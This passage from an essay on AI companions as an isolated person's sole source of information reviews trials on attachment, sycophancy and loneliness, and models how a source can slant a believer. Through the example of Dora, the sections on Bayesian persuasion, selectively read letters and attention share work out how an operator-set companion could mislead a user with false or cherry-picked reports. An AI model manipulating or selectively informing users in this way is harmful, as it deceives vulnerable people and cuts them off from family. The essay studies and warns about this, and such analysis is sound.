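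Even a clear result from those tasks would need careful interpretation, because the steering vector changed more than the model's friendliness. The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very friendly one, though both settings were more extreme than any in the trial. If the friendly versions persuaded people better, that might be because they tend to agree with people, and attachment might have little to do with it.

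One belief did change in the trial. After a month with a friendly version, participants were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, while a single session had no detectable effect. The researchers assigned personal wellbeing and public policy as subjects and did not set the AI to argue for this belief, so repeated contact alone seems to have shifted it. Attachment need not explain this, because the friendly versions talked as if they had emotions and a past, and participants may simply have taken some of that as evidence.

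*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind, measured both how close people felt to a chatbot and how willing they were to follow its advice. The 992 participants asked the chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about the user from earlier days, another received summaries of their previous conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to follow its advice. The daily rise in closeness was about a fifth of the ordinary day-to-day variation in a person's answers, and the daily rise in willingness to follow advice was about a twelfth.

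The study was not designed to show whether people followed the advice because they felt closer to the chatbot, and two of its other results count against a simple link. Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day, which would be a good reason to take its advice with or without a bond. On the first day, people who had either personalized version were less willing to follow its advice than people who had the plain one, yet they felt about as close to it. So something can change how readily people take advice without changing how close they feel.

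Memory did not make people feel closer either, which is surprising because remembering what someone said last week seems central to keeping them company. Kirk and colleagues offer a possible reason. Even among participants whose AI had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalized. Warmth may make people feel known, and real memory may add little to that feeling, at least over the first few weeks. Akbulut and colleagues found, however, that the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the version that had memory, although people did not report being more open with it.

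The evidence that real attachment to an AI can change someone's beliefs comes mainly from personal accounts. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with AI companions, most of which ran on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. One participant credited a companion with their decision to leave a religion. That would be a far deeper change than a few points on a question about bus services, but it is an anecdote. People leave religions for many reasons and may misjudge which one mattered. This person had also written instructions that shaped the companion's personality, so it may have been repeating doubts they already had. They were not isolated either, as they had a husband, who had once asked them to end the relationship with the AI.

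The same interviews suggest that attachment could also add to influence less directly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions, with GPT-5. Users complained that their companions had lost their humour or no longer spoke freely, but few ended the relationship. They reworded their messages to avoid refusals, revised their instructions or moved the companion to another company's model. Most saw the change as something the company had done to the companion. An attached user may therefore keep listening to and trusting a companion after its operator has changed what it says, even while distrusting the operator.

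Attachment also made these users watchful, and they noticed the new tone almost at once. Dora would probably notice too if her companion stopped being funny, but it would be much harder for her to notice if it began choosing her five news items differently.

Strangers' arguments already persuade people, so a companion does not need a bond to persuade. Attachment more plausibly adds to its influence by increasing the time people spend with it. Someone who looks forward to talking with a companion gives it more chances to make an argument and is less likely to switch it off when the subject turns to politics. This is an inference from the trials on attachment and the earlier persuasion experiments, and a study that tested attachment and persuasion together could prove it wrong.

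### Whether lonely people react more strongly

Guingrich and Graziano measured how far participants attributed human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain. People who were lonelier at the start did not do this more than others (a correlation of 0.03), but people who said at the start that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to did it noticeably more (0.40).

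The standard loneliness questionnaire measures how often someone feels left out or without companionship, not whether they want to do something about it. Long-term loneliness can make people withdraw. Dora, who rather enjoyed the quiet when she lay awake, might be very isolated but have little wish for a machine to be a person, while a recent widow with many visitors might wish for that strongly.

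The researchers also grouped the Replika users by loneliness, low self-esteem, mental health problems and similar signs of vulnerability. The 31 more vulnerable users did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. With groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up. The question was also about their relationships with other people, not whether Replika had changed their opinions.

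Results are worse among people who seek out companions for themselves. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an account from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. Among users with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly when they had come to the service mainly for companionship, although at first sight heavier users seemed to be doing better. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also tended to have lower wellbeing.

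Just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chat histories that 244 users donated, more than 80% of sessions focused on emotional or social support. Asking people why they use a chatbot would miss much of this emotional and social use.

The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether heavy use lowered anyone's wellbeing. Unhappy people with few friends have an obvious reason to spend more time with a chatbot and tell it their troubles.

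### Could loneliness and companion use feed each other?

Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle in which people with few contacts turn to a companion, spend time with it that they might have spent with others, and end up lonelier and with fewer contacts, so they turn to it more. If this happens, it would affect the companion's influence as well as the person's wellbeing, because each lost contact may also have been another source of information. The companion would supply a larger share of what the person hears, even if its arguments got no better.

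Much of the same team looked for part of this loop in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and tell them more at the end. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

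The size of this link is easiest to see in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. A participant whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. The part of the link that runs through human contact is the product of the two:

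*0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02*

This is very small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained users had lower wellbeing mainly because they had less human contact, since the rest of the association was not statistically significant. But their best estimate for the rest was 0.06, more than twice the part explained by reduced human contact. The true value could be zero, but most of the association could also have some other cause.

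The study also can't show that chatbot use replaced time with people. The researchers measured time spent with others in person only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use, so heavier chatbot use could have come before or after less time with people. For example, someone who loses touch with friends after moving to a new city may start using a chatbot more. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later once the researchers allowed for how people had felt at the start and how much they still used chatbots.

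Another problem is that nearly 63% of participants did not return, largely because they were no longer active on the recruitment site, and heavy users were especially likely to be missing. The researchers adjusted for known differences between those who stayed and those who left, but if the people most withdrawn from others also stopped answering surveys, the study would underestimate the loop. The sample was also young, with a median age of 27 at the start. Zhang and colleagues list other work from 2026, by Folk and Dunn, among studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less offline social contact.

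The randomised trials, which are much better at showing cause, have so far found no such harm. Guingrich and Graziano detected no effect of Replika on loneliness or on the quality of people's social lives. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players, but the difference had disappeared by the third week. A companion that satisfied people's need for company should have had the opposite effect. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly and cold versions left people equally lonely and equally connected to others, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny harm from friendliness over that period. But the trial compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show what would have happened without any.

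The results of a larger experiment fall somewhere in between. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk with ChatGPT every day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less, as one would expect if the chatbot replaced some human company. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent on it. All of these differences were small, and because every participant used the chatbot, the changes over time may have had other causes.

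Companions can also make people feel better, at least for a while. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood was slightly better, by 2.5 points, after talking with a friendly version than after talking with a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Two of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said that their companion had made them less lonely, and another said it had helped them "to be more social with humans". Such accounts deserve some caution, because Replika users who saw it as more human reported more benefit to their relationships but scored no better on a separate questionnaire about their social lives.

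A companion could also work against the loop. ElliQ already supports video calls to relatives, and a companion that suggested calling a daughter might increase its user's human contact. Zhang and colleagues recommend designs in which the AI joins in with family or friends instead of competing with them. None of the trials described here tested such prompts, and none lasted longer than a month. If a companion does displace human contact, it may do so over years, as visits become rarer and friends die or move away.

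People may also ask others for advice less, even if they see them just as often. At the end of their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be asking various people for advice. Users of the plain chatbot and of the one with memory had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Comfort held steady among users of the version that worked from a questionnaire, possibly because the way it drew on a file of facts made it seem more like a machine. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the decline may have another cause, but the difference between versions suggests that design matters. If Dora reacted the same way, she could still chat with her neighbour every week but stop asking him whether what she had heard was true.

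## What could a sole source make a careful person believe?

The persuasion experiments measured how much ordinary people's views changed after they talked with an AI. Economists have studied, in theory, how much someone could change a perfectly careful reasoner's views by controlling her information. Even a perfectly careful reasoner will often make a choice she would have avoided if she had known everything. How often this happens depends less on her intelligence than on how well she understands how her source selects what to report.

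Suppose Dora wonders whether her daughter would rather she didn't call. Dora is too polite to ask, but the companion relays her daughter's messages and could give her some idea. Before it says anything, Dora thinks there is a 30% chance that her daughter would rather she didn't call. She will keep calling unless she comes to think the chance is at least 50%. The operator earns more when Dora spends her evenings talking to the companion, so it gains if she stops calling her daughter.

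### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. If the companion says "she would rather not", Dora should ask how likely it was to say so if it is true, and how likely if it is false:

*new belief = (0.3 × t) / (0.3 × t + 0.7 × f)*

Here *t* is the chance of hearing those words when they are true, and *f* is the chance of hearing them when they are false. If the two are equal, hearing the words leaves her belief at 30%.

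The same rule is easier to use with odds. A belief of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and each report multiplies the odds by *t/f*.

### A companion whose rule she knows

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full result. The best choice gets a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

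An operator could do the same to Dora. It sets the companion to say "she would rather not" whenever that is true, and also in 3/7 of the cases where it is false. Imagine a hundred women in Dora's position, each with a daughter of her own:

| | Hears "she would rather not" | Hears "she would be glad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter would rather not be called | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Daughter would be glad of a call | 30 | 40 | 70 |
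| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty women hear the discouraging report, and it is true for exactly half of them, so each gives it a 50% chance of being true and stops calling. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a person who is exactly undecided does what the source prefers. The other forty women are certain that their daughters would be glad. Dora therefore stops calling 60% of the time, yet the average belief across the hundred women is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

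None of the women would stop calling their daughters without a report, and thirty would stop if they had full information. Under the slanted rule sixty would stop, including thirty whose daughters would miss the calls.

The operator can't get more than 60% of the women to stop. Someone who expected to be more convinced tomorrow ought to be more convinced already, so the average belief has to stay at 30% under any rule that the women understand. Every woman who stops has a belief of at least 50%. If a share *p* of them stop, the average is at least 0.5 × *p*, so *p* can be at most 0.6. If the companion gave the false report in 4/7 of the cases, seventy women would hear it, but their belief would be only 43% and they would all go on calling.

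In general, the limit is the starting belief divided by the belief at which the person acts. If Dora would stop calling only when she was 90% sure, the operator could make her stop at most 33% of the time, barely more often than if she had full information. A person who wants strong evidence before she ends a relationship has some protection, even from a source she can't check.

The argument depends on the operator fixing the rule in advance and the companion sticking to it. This suits software fairly well, since an operator can write one set of instructions and apply it in thousands of homes. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples, such as a school that commits to a coarse grading policy. They also prove that a source that can't commit in this way can't gain more than one that can. But they also assume that the listener knows the rule, which is much harder to believe of Dora because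 users normally don't see a companion's instructions.

### When she is wrong about the rule

Suppose instead that Dora thinks the companion is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. Each report that her daughter would rather not be called then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. One false report raises her belief from 30% to 79%, and a second raises it to 97%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly both times, and her only mistake is in how reliable she thinks the companion is.

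The 60% limit no longer holds. If the companion gives the false report in every home, all hundred women become 79% sure that their daughters would not be glad to hear from them, and they stop calling, although seventy of the daughters would be glad. A woman who trusted the companion this much would expect that report only 34% of the time, but each woman hears only her own companion and can't compare its report with what the others were told.

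A careful person should give the second report full weight only if it brings new evidence. She learns almost nothing if the companion repeats on Tuesday what it said on Monday. If it mentions a new message in which her daughter sounded tired, she might reasonably count that separately, even though the same slant affects both reports. A sycophantic companion, which reflects her own worries back to her, would tempt her to count her own opinion as evidence.

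Now an old friend of Dora's daughter phones Dora. The friend is honest, and Dora trusts her exactly as much as she trusts the companion. The friend says that Dora's daughter loves the calls, and says so again the following week with fresh news. Each report divides the odds by 9.

| Latest report | Odds that her daughter would rather not be called | Dora's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
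| Companion, first false report | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| Companion, second false report | 243 to 7 | 97% |
| Friend, first true report | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| Friend, second true report | 3 to 7 | 30% |

The friend's first report isn't enough to get Dora to pick up the telephone. The second returns her estimate to where it started, but without the companion the same two reports would have lowered it to below 1%. A second source can therefore cancel a false report and still leave her worse informed than if the companion had said nothing.

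The result also depends on Dora trusting the companion and the friend equally and hearing the same number of reports from each. If she thought the friend was right only 70% of the time, two reports from the friend would lower her belief only from 97% to 86%, and it would take five to bring it below 50%. A companion that talks with her many times a day also has far more chances to tell her something new than a friend who calls once a week.

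However, this arithmetic keeps her trust in each source fixed, and a real disagreement might change it. The contradiction could make her doubt the companion, in which case one call could change her belief more than the table shows. It could also make her doubt the friend, because a careful person who is 97% sure has some reason to think that whoever disagrees is mistaken. A second source therefore probably helps more if she hears it before the companion has convinced her.

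### Misleading her with true statements

So far the companion has made false statements, which somebody could in principle catch. It could get a similar result by leaving things out. GPT-4o sometimes misled people this way when it had to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. A companion that summarizes letters has to leave something out every day.

Suppose Dora's daughter writes a letter with ten remarks about their calls, four weary and six cheerful. Dora believes that a daughter who would rather not be called sounds weary in 60% of such remarks, and one who is glad of the calls sounds weary in 40%. Each weary remark multiplies the odds that her daughter would rather not be called by 1.5, and each cheerful one divides them by 1.5.

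If Dora hears the whole letter, her belief falls from 30% to 16%. If the companion reads her only the four weary remarks, in her daughter's own words, and she takes them for everything her daughter wrote on the subject, her belief rises to 68%. Including one cheerful remark would make the selection sound more balanced but still leave her at 59%.

In *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries*, Li (2007) studied go-betweens, such as critics and physicians, who want to push an agenda but also to appear objective. In that model, a biased go-between passes on other people's information selectively. A companion that relays family letters is in the same position, and its operator has a reason to let some unwelcome news through so that the companion appears objective.

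*Media Power* (Prat, 2015), a working paper on elections, models hidden selection. A media owner receives so many news items that some always favour the owner's preferred candidate, and the owner can choose to publish only those. Voters see a few items and don't know how many the owner had. Prat notes that the owner would have less power if voters could see how many items each outlet reported. The equivalent for Dora would be knowing that she had heard only four of her daughter's ten remarks.

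### What a sceptic can learn from silence

Once Dora knows that six remarks are missing and that the operator wants her to call less, she can guess what was in them. In some circumstances, a person who reasons this way can work out everything a source leaves out.

Suppose the operator also sells a home-care plan, which an inspector has graded from 1 to 5. The companion may keep quiet about the grade but can't misstate it, because Dora could ask to see the certificate. If the grade is 5, the companion will announce it, so silence means 4 or lower. But silence then makes a plan with a 4 look worse than it is, so the companion will announce a 4 as well. Now silence means 3 or lower, and the same argument applies to 3 and then to 2, so a sceptical listener who hears nothing concludes that the grade is 1.

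Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this kind of reasoning to ask when people need competing sources. A listener may not need any, they found, if she thinks strategically and is well informed both about the subject and about what the source wants. That would be very good news for someone with a sole mediator. Unfortunately, Dora would have to meet conditions that are easy to meet for a home-care grade and hard to meet for most of what a companion tells her:

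- She has to know that the information exists. She can't become suspicious about a letter she has never heard of.
- She has to know which way the operator wants to push her, and it has to be the same way whatever the facts are.
- The companion's statements have to be checkable, or at least hard to falsify. Her daughter's mood comes with no certificate.
- Silence has to be unusual. A companion that picks five news items from several hundred is silent about nearly everything, mostly for innocent reasons, so she can't assume the worst about every omission.

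*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model should cost less to buy and fuel over its lifetime than some of its competitors. A sceptical buyer would ask about the competitors that aren't on the chart. She can do this because she knows that other furnaces exist, and perhaps because another shop sells them.

She may not need to know how much the source has found out. In a model by Escudé (2023), the source gathers information in secret and has only limited scope to misreport it. If both sides correctly anticipate each other's behaviour, the listener treats every claim with maximum scepticism and still learns everything the source discovered. But scepticism and the limit on misreporting matter even more when she doesn't know how much the source has found out.

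According to Milgrom and Roberts, a second source can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication if its interests are sufficiently opposed to those of the first. Any fact about the care plan then helps one side or the other, and the side it helps will bring it up, so Dora can listen to both without guessing at their motives. Two sources that share an interest don't guarantee this. If the town pays for both the companion and the local newsletter, both may lack a reason to mention a complaint about the town's care service.

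More sources aren't always better, either. Thordal-Le Quement analysed a situation in which a person consults experts one after another, with some effort each time, without knowing which of them are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones so that she will stop asking, and she can end up worse off when there are more experts or when they are more trustworthy on average. If telephoning takes effort, a companion that sounds fair may keep Dora from making a call that would have corrected what it told her.

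### How much of her attention it has

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, wanted to compare the influence of television channels, newspapers and websites. *Media Power* (2018), the published version of the 2015 paper, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they wouldn't make if reporting were unbiased. Since nobody knows exactly how voters react to bias, the measure gives an upper limit on that power under a range of assumptions about voters.

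A source's attention share is the fraction of a person's news attention that goes to it. If each source counts equally, a person's only source has all of her attention, and each of four sources has a quarter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay by Prat, uses hours instead, so a channel that someone watches for three of her four weekly hours of news has a share of 75%.

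Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, derive the simplest version of the formula from an election between two candidates, A and B. With unbiased reporting, B would get a share *s* of the votes. A source with an average attention share *a* then puts all its weight behind A. In the worst case, it wins over a share *a* of the electorate, including that share of B's supporters, and B is left with (1 − *a*) × *s*. The strongest opponent whom the source can bring down to a tie is the one for whom

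*(1 − a) × s = 1/2*

Without the bias, that opponent would have led by 2*s* − 1. Substituting for *s* gives the source's power:

*power = a / (1 − a)*

Prat caps power at 1, or 100%. A source with a third of all attention could wipe out a lead of 50 percentage points, such as 75% to 25%. A source with half could defeat a candidate whom everybody would otherwise have supported.

This assumes that all voters take the news at face value. If only a share *ν* of them are naive in this sense and the news can't sway anyone else, *νa* replaces *a* in the formula. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, that a source could erase.

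| Attention share | All voters naive | Half naive | A quarter naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| One third | 50 | 20 | 9 |
| 50% | 100 | 33 | 14 |
| 90% | 100 | 82 | 29 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 33 |

As a source's attention share nears one, its power depends almost entirely on how many people are naive. *Who Controls the Votes?* (Kurczy, 2018) finds that a single source reaching a whole electorate has 100% power if everyone is naive and none if everyone is sophisticated.

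Estimates of how many people are naive vary widely. Prat (2015) inferred a naive share of 8.5% from a finding that the arrival of the Fox News channel raised the Republican vote by up to 0.7 percentage points. At that share, even a source with everyone's full attention could erase a lead of only about 9 points. But another study of Fox News, which Prat also considers, implies a naive share several times larger. Both estimates come from people who could change the channel, so they may be a poor guide to people who have only one source.

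Kennedy and Prat also show why audience size can be a poor guide to a source's power. In their example, six sources each reach a third of the voters, so they look equally important by the usual measures of audience. But the source whose viewers have no other news has a power of 50%, while those whose audiences follow three sources have 12.5% each. In surveys from 36 countries, the leading media organisation had an attention share of about 12% in the average country, and the BBC had 34% in Britain. A companion that brought Dora nearly all her news would have a far higher share than either, though only in one home.

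The election formula describes a whole electorate, but Prat's model also applies to one person. Suppose Dora hears many reports about the town's plan to stop the evening bus, counts those for and against, and sides with the majority. If a quarter of the reports come from a companion that always favours the plan, more than two-thirds of the others have to be against it before she opposes it. If half come from the companion, even unanimous opposition elsewhere can only produce a tie. A source that supplies half of what a naive listener hears therefore has her fully in its power, even if she has other sources.

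However, counting reports equally is a harsh assumption. One phone call takes up a tiny share of Dora's attention, but if she hears how delighted her daughter is to talk to her, it could outweigh a month of the companion's reports. Attention share measures how much a source can tell her, which matters less when she can get better evidence in a few minutes.

### Convictions, distrust and experience

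A strong prior belief slows this down. If Dora begins only 1% sure that her daughter would rather not be called, the same two false reports that took her to 97% now take her to 45%, and she keeps calling. Prat treats voters' existing political opinions similarly, as evidence they collected before the campaign began. Dora has a lifetime of such evidence about her daughter. She has much less about a new bus plan or a new care worker, so a companion could influence her more easily on those subjects.

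Even partial distrust helps. Suppose Dora thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator has set the companion to say "she would rather not" whatever the truth is, and that otherwise it is right 90% of the time. The first report takes her to 58% and the second to 64%, but then her belief begins to fall. A source that is right 90% of the time should occasionally say something different, so a long run of identical reports looks more and more like a fixed message. After eleven reports she is back below 50%. If she had begun with a suspicion of 40%, no number of such reports would have brought her to her threshold.

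If she distrusts the companion enough to ignore it completely, it can't mislead her, but she also learns nothing from it, so she stays at 30% even when her daughter really would prefer fewer calls. This matters little for someone with a second source. Prat's 2015 paper notes that, under the right assumptions, a biased owner's power can fall to zero unless that owner controls all the sources. The exception is presumably there because people who distrust their only source have nothing else to go on, and may choose badly even if they believe none of what it tells them.

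Direct experience is a source that no operator fully controls. The companion can't persuade Dora that her knee has stopped hurting, or that it is snowing when she can see through the window that it isn't. Failed predictions are also evidence. If the companion says her daughter won't come in the spring and her daughter arrives in April, Dora should trust it less on related matters. She can't check other people's feelings, distant events or the reasons behind decisions this way, and these are much of what a companion relays.

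Some false beliefs also prevent the experience that would correct them. If Dora stops calling because she thinks her calls are unwelcome, she never learns that they were welcome. Under the operator's best rule in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the companion says "she would be glad" only when it is true, so every call Dora makes goes well and the companion would seem to her to have always been right.

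## What has isolation done to people's beliefs without AI?

The careful reasoner in those models thinks equally well alone or with others, but a real person might not. After days without a human voice, Dora could be anxious enough to accept an argument she would normally pick apart, or so glad to have something to listen to that she asks to hear it again.

Isolated people also tend to have few sources of information, so it is hard to tell whether being alone or lacking sources changes their minds. A student who spends a day alone in a dark room has heard other views all his life and will hear them again the next day, while a prisoner in a crowded cell may learn only what his captors let through. Researchers have studied both situations, and the results differ.

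### A day in a dark room

In the early 1950s, Western officials feared that communist interrogators had learned how to change prisoners' attitudes. Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, didn't know what the interrogators did, but he thought "one possible factor was perceptual isolation", according to the magazine Canada's History. Canada's Defence Research Board secretly paid him to study it.

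Hebb's colleagues William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott had student volunteers lie in a small cubicle, wearing frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs and hearing only a fan. After about 20 hours, the students heard recordings that argued for ghosts, poltergeists and extrasensory perception. A review in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (1961) describes the material as 90 minutes of talk in a boring monotone. A comparison group heard the recordings without being confined, and both groups rated their beliefs before and after.

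Both groups moved towards belief, but the confined students moved further. They also came to find the subject more interesting and important. No one followed them up systematically, though for some the change lasted at least three or four days.

The experiment was small. The 1961 review reports 24 confined students and 27 others, while Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist who later ran his own version, reports 14 and 17. In *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (1963), he writes that 9 of the 14 confined students asked to hear the material again, compared with 2 of the 17 others, although the researchers offered the others extra pay for each repeat. So the confined students may have changed more because they listened more. It was also easy to change their minds on this topic, since most of them knew little about the evidence for or against psychic phenomena.

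### Soldiers who noticed the attempt

A much larger programme in California tried to confirm the McGill result and mostly failed. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes work for the US Army in which 176 soldiers, chosen at random from volunteers, entered dark, soundproof cubicles for up to four days. Another 176 volunteers lived almost normally on the base. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early.

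One experiment repeated the McGill test on a topic the men already had opinions about, the Turks. After 48 hours, 45 isolated men and 64 others could listen as often as they liked to a three-minute message that contradicted their view. The isolated men asked for more repeats, as the McGill students had, but their attitudes did not shift more. A simple average of the subgroup results is 3.0 points for the isolated men and 4.8 for the others, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

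The men also took a test of conformity. Each had to say which of three bursts of tones matched a standard, after hearing what he believed were three other soldiers' answers. The voices were recordings, and on 6 of the 18 problems they agreed on a wrong answer. The 79 men who completed the test gave that answer about 30% of the time, and the isolated men conformed no more than the others. Among the 49 men who had made mistakes on a practice test, Myers and colleagues found more conformity in the less intelligent isolated men, but this is weak evidence because the difference appeared only in that subgroup. The test also left out the 19 men who had started isolation but had not lasted long enough to take it, and isolation might have affected them most.

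The third experiment's purpose was less obvious. The researchers told 124 men that they were memorizing words, and repeatedly paired "Greeks" with pleasant words and "Armenians" with unpleasant ones, or the reverse. Most participants didn't work out the purpose. Among those who didn't, the isolated men's ratings of the two groups moved apart by 2.7 points in the intended direction, compared with 0.5 for the men who weren't isolated. Isolated men who recognized the purpose tended to resist. Once isolation ended, the difference between isolated and other men disappeared.

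The army report's conclusions list "increased susceptibility to influence" as an effect of isolation, but these experiments don't support a claim that broad. They suggest that isolation may make people easier to influence when they don't notice the attempt, though it may also make them more likely to notice because they have little else to do.

### Suedfeld's test

Suedfeld knew of the army's results when he designed his experiment at Princeton. He suspected that the soldiers had held their opinions too firmly and had seen through the propaganda. So from 334 student volunteers he chose 60 who were neutral about the Turks and told them that the study was about memory.

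Half the participants lay in a dark, quiet chamber for a day. The others spent the day in Princeton, mostly in the university library, and slept in the laboratory. Everyone then heard a recording once, in the dark. It made a strong case for the Turks, followed by a slightly weaker case against them. Participants rated the Turks on three scales (good to bad, pleasant to unpleasant and clean to dirty), for a combined score between 3 and 21.

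The isolated students became 2.5 points more favourable and the others 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 100, isolation would have added about 12 points to the effect of the recording. That is roughly as large as the effect of the AI that beat the debaters, but Suedfeld's figure is only the extra effect of hearing the same argument after a day alone. His estimate is based on just 60 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

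Extra listening cannot explain this result, because no one could ask for a repeat. Better attention probably can't either, since both groups remembered about 42 of the recording's 72 ideas. Suedfeld thought that people in a very bare environment process information more simply, so they accept the first case they hear and don't weigh the second against it. In line with this, the shift was largest (4.2 points) among isolated students who had scored as the most black-and-white thinkers on an earlier test, and smallest (1.0) among the more flexible ones, though each of these groups had only ten people.

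Participants may have noticed the attempt to persuade them despite the disguise. Suedfeld chose not to ask them, because the question itself could have made them suspicious. He also measured their attitudes minutes after the recording, so he couldn't tell how long the change lasted.

### Isolation or the expectation of it?

Some effects of early isolation experiments may have come from the way researchers staged them. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours. The students were not deprived of much, since they could move about, eat a sandwich and hear birds and footsteps outside. For half of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history in view of a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", and pointed out a panic button. The experimenter told the others that they were only a comparison group. Afterwards, the two groups differed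 on several tests that earlier researchers had used to show harm from sensory deprivation.

Orne and Scheibe did not measure attitudes, so their results do not account for Suedfeld's finding. But a person who expects a dark room to weaken his mind may resist an argument there less confidently. Suedfeld came to think the procedures had distorted the early research. According to a page on his work at the University of British Columbia, *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments*, panic buttons and restrictions on movement caused stress that had nothing to do with reduced stimulation.

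His later work put isolation to other uses, such as helping people to smoke less. In 1976 he and Philip Tetlock published a paper on making beliefs unstable without any persuasive message, according to UBC's list of his publications. If solitude by itself loosens a belief, that effect would be distinct from the effect of having only one source. Whoever speaks to the person next would then have an advantage, whether that is a truthful daughter or a biased AI companion.

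Dora has daylight, household noises and a device that chats to her many times a day, so she would lack the sensory monotony that may have caused much of Suedfeld's effect. The finding that isolated people want to hear a voice applies more easily to her. At McGill and in California, they asked for more of the message even when it was dull or contradicted them. But in further army tests, isolated men did not reliably seek out music or tones more than others did, and many just wanted peace until their four days were over.

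### Prisoners who heard one side

In Korean War prison camps, Chinese staff ran a long campaign to convert captured soldiers, most of whom lived in groups. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed Americans returning home in 1953 and described the campaign in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). Camp staff removed officers and natural leaders, broke up friendships and recruited informers, until the men no longer trusted one another enough to compare opinions. The staff supplied communist newspapers and lectures. They withheld much of the mail but let through letters with bad news, and told men who received no mail that their families had forgotten them.

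A prisoner in such a camp had hundreds of people around him but almost no second source of information. His captors controlled his mail from home, and informers kept him from talking openly with other prisoners. Passing on only the letters with bad news resembles what the companion does when it reads Dora only her daughter's weary remarks, because in both cases the messages can be genuine and still mislead.

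Schein and two colleagues developed the account further in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), a book about American civilians in Chinese prisons. They divided the process into three stages. First, captors weaken whatever supports the prisoner's beliefs and self-image (unfreezing). The prisoner then looks for a new way to make sense of his situation (changing), and the people around him reward and confirm what he finds (refreezing). In Suedfeld's summary of Schein's view, a prisoner whose captors control all his information sees a world that seems unanimous, and may eventually accept its viewpoint because he has nothing else to reason with.

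The methods involved far more than controlling information. Guards sometimes manacled a prisoner so that he needed his cellmates' help to eat, while the cellmates accused him day and night and kept him from sleeping. Some prisoners found solitary confinement less threatening than living with cellmates who had already "reformed", and being alone gave them relief from influence. In other cases, solitary confinement left the interrogator as the only person a prisoner could talk to, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to a sole mediator.

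Few soldiers held on to new beliefs. About 4,400 American prisoners came home, and 21 refused to. Some of the 21 may have feared prosecution for what they had done in the camps more than they admired communism, and most of the 21 later left China. Many other prisoners collaborated, for example by signing petitions or making broadcasts, but Schein found little real conversion among them. Some prisoners came out more hostile to communism than before.

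This is only partial evidence that beliefs formed under a single source collapse when other sources return. A prisoner who signed a petition to get better food may never have believed it, in which case his later statements can't show how long beliefs last. Release also ended the hunger and threats at the same time as it restored newspapers and family, and the men came home to a country that punished communist sympathies. Any of these could have changed what they said.

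The soldiers also went hungry and knew that the camp staff were their enemies. Dora has no such warning about her companion, which is kind to her. The camps show that years of controlled information usually fail to convert people who distrust and resent the source, but they show much less about the effect of a source that people like.

### One other voice

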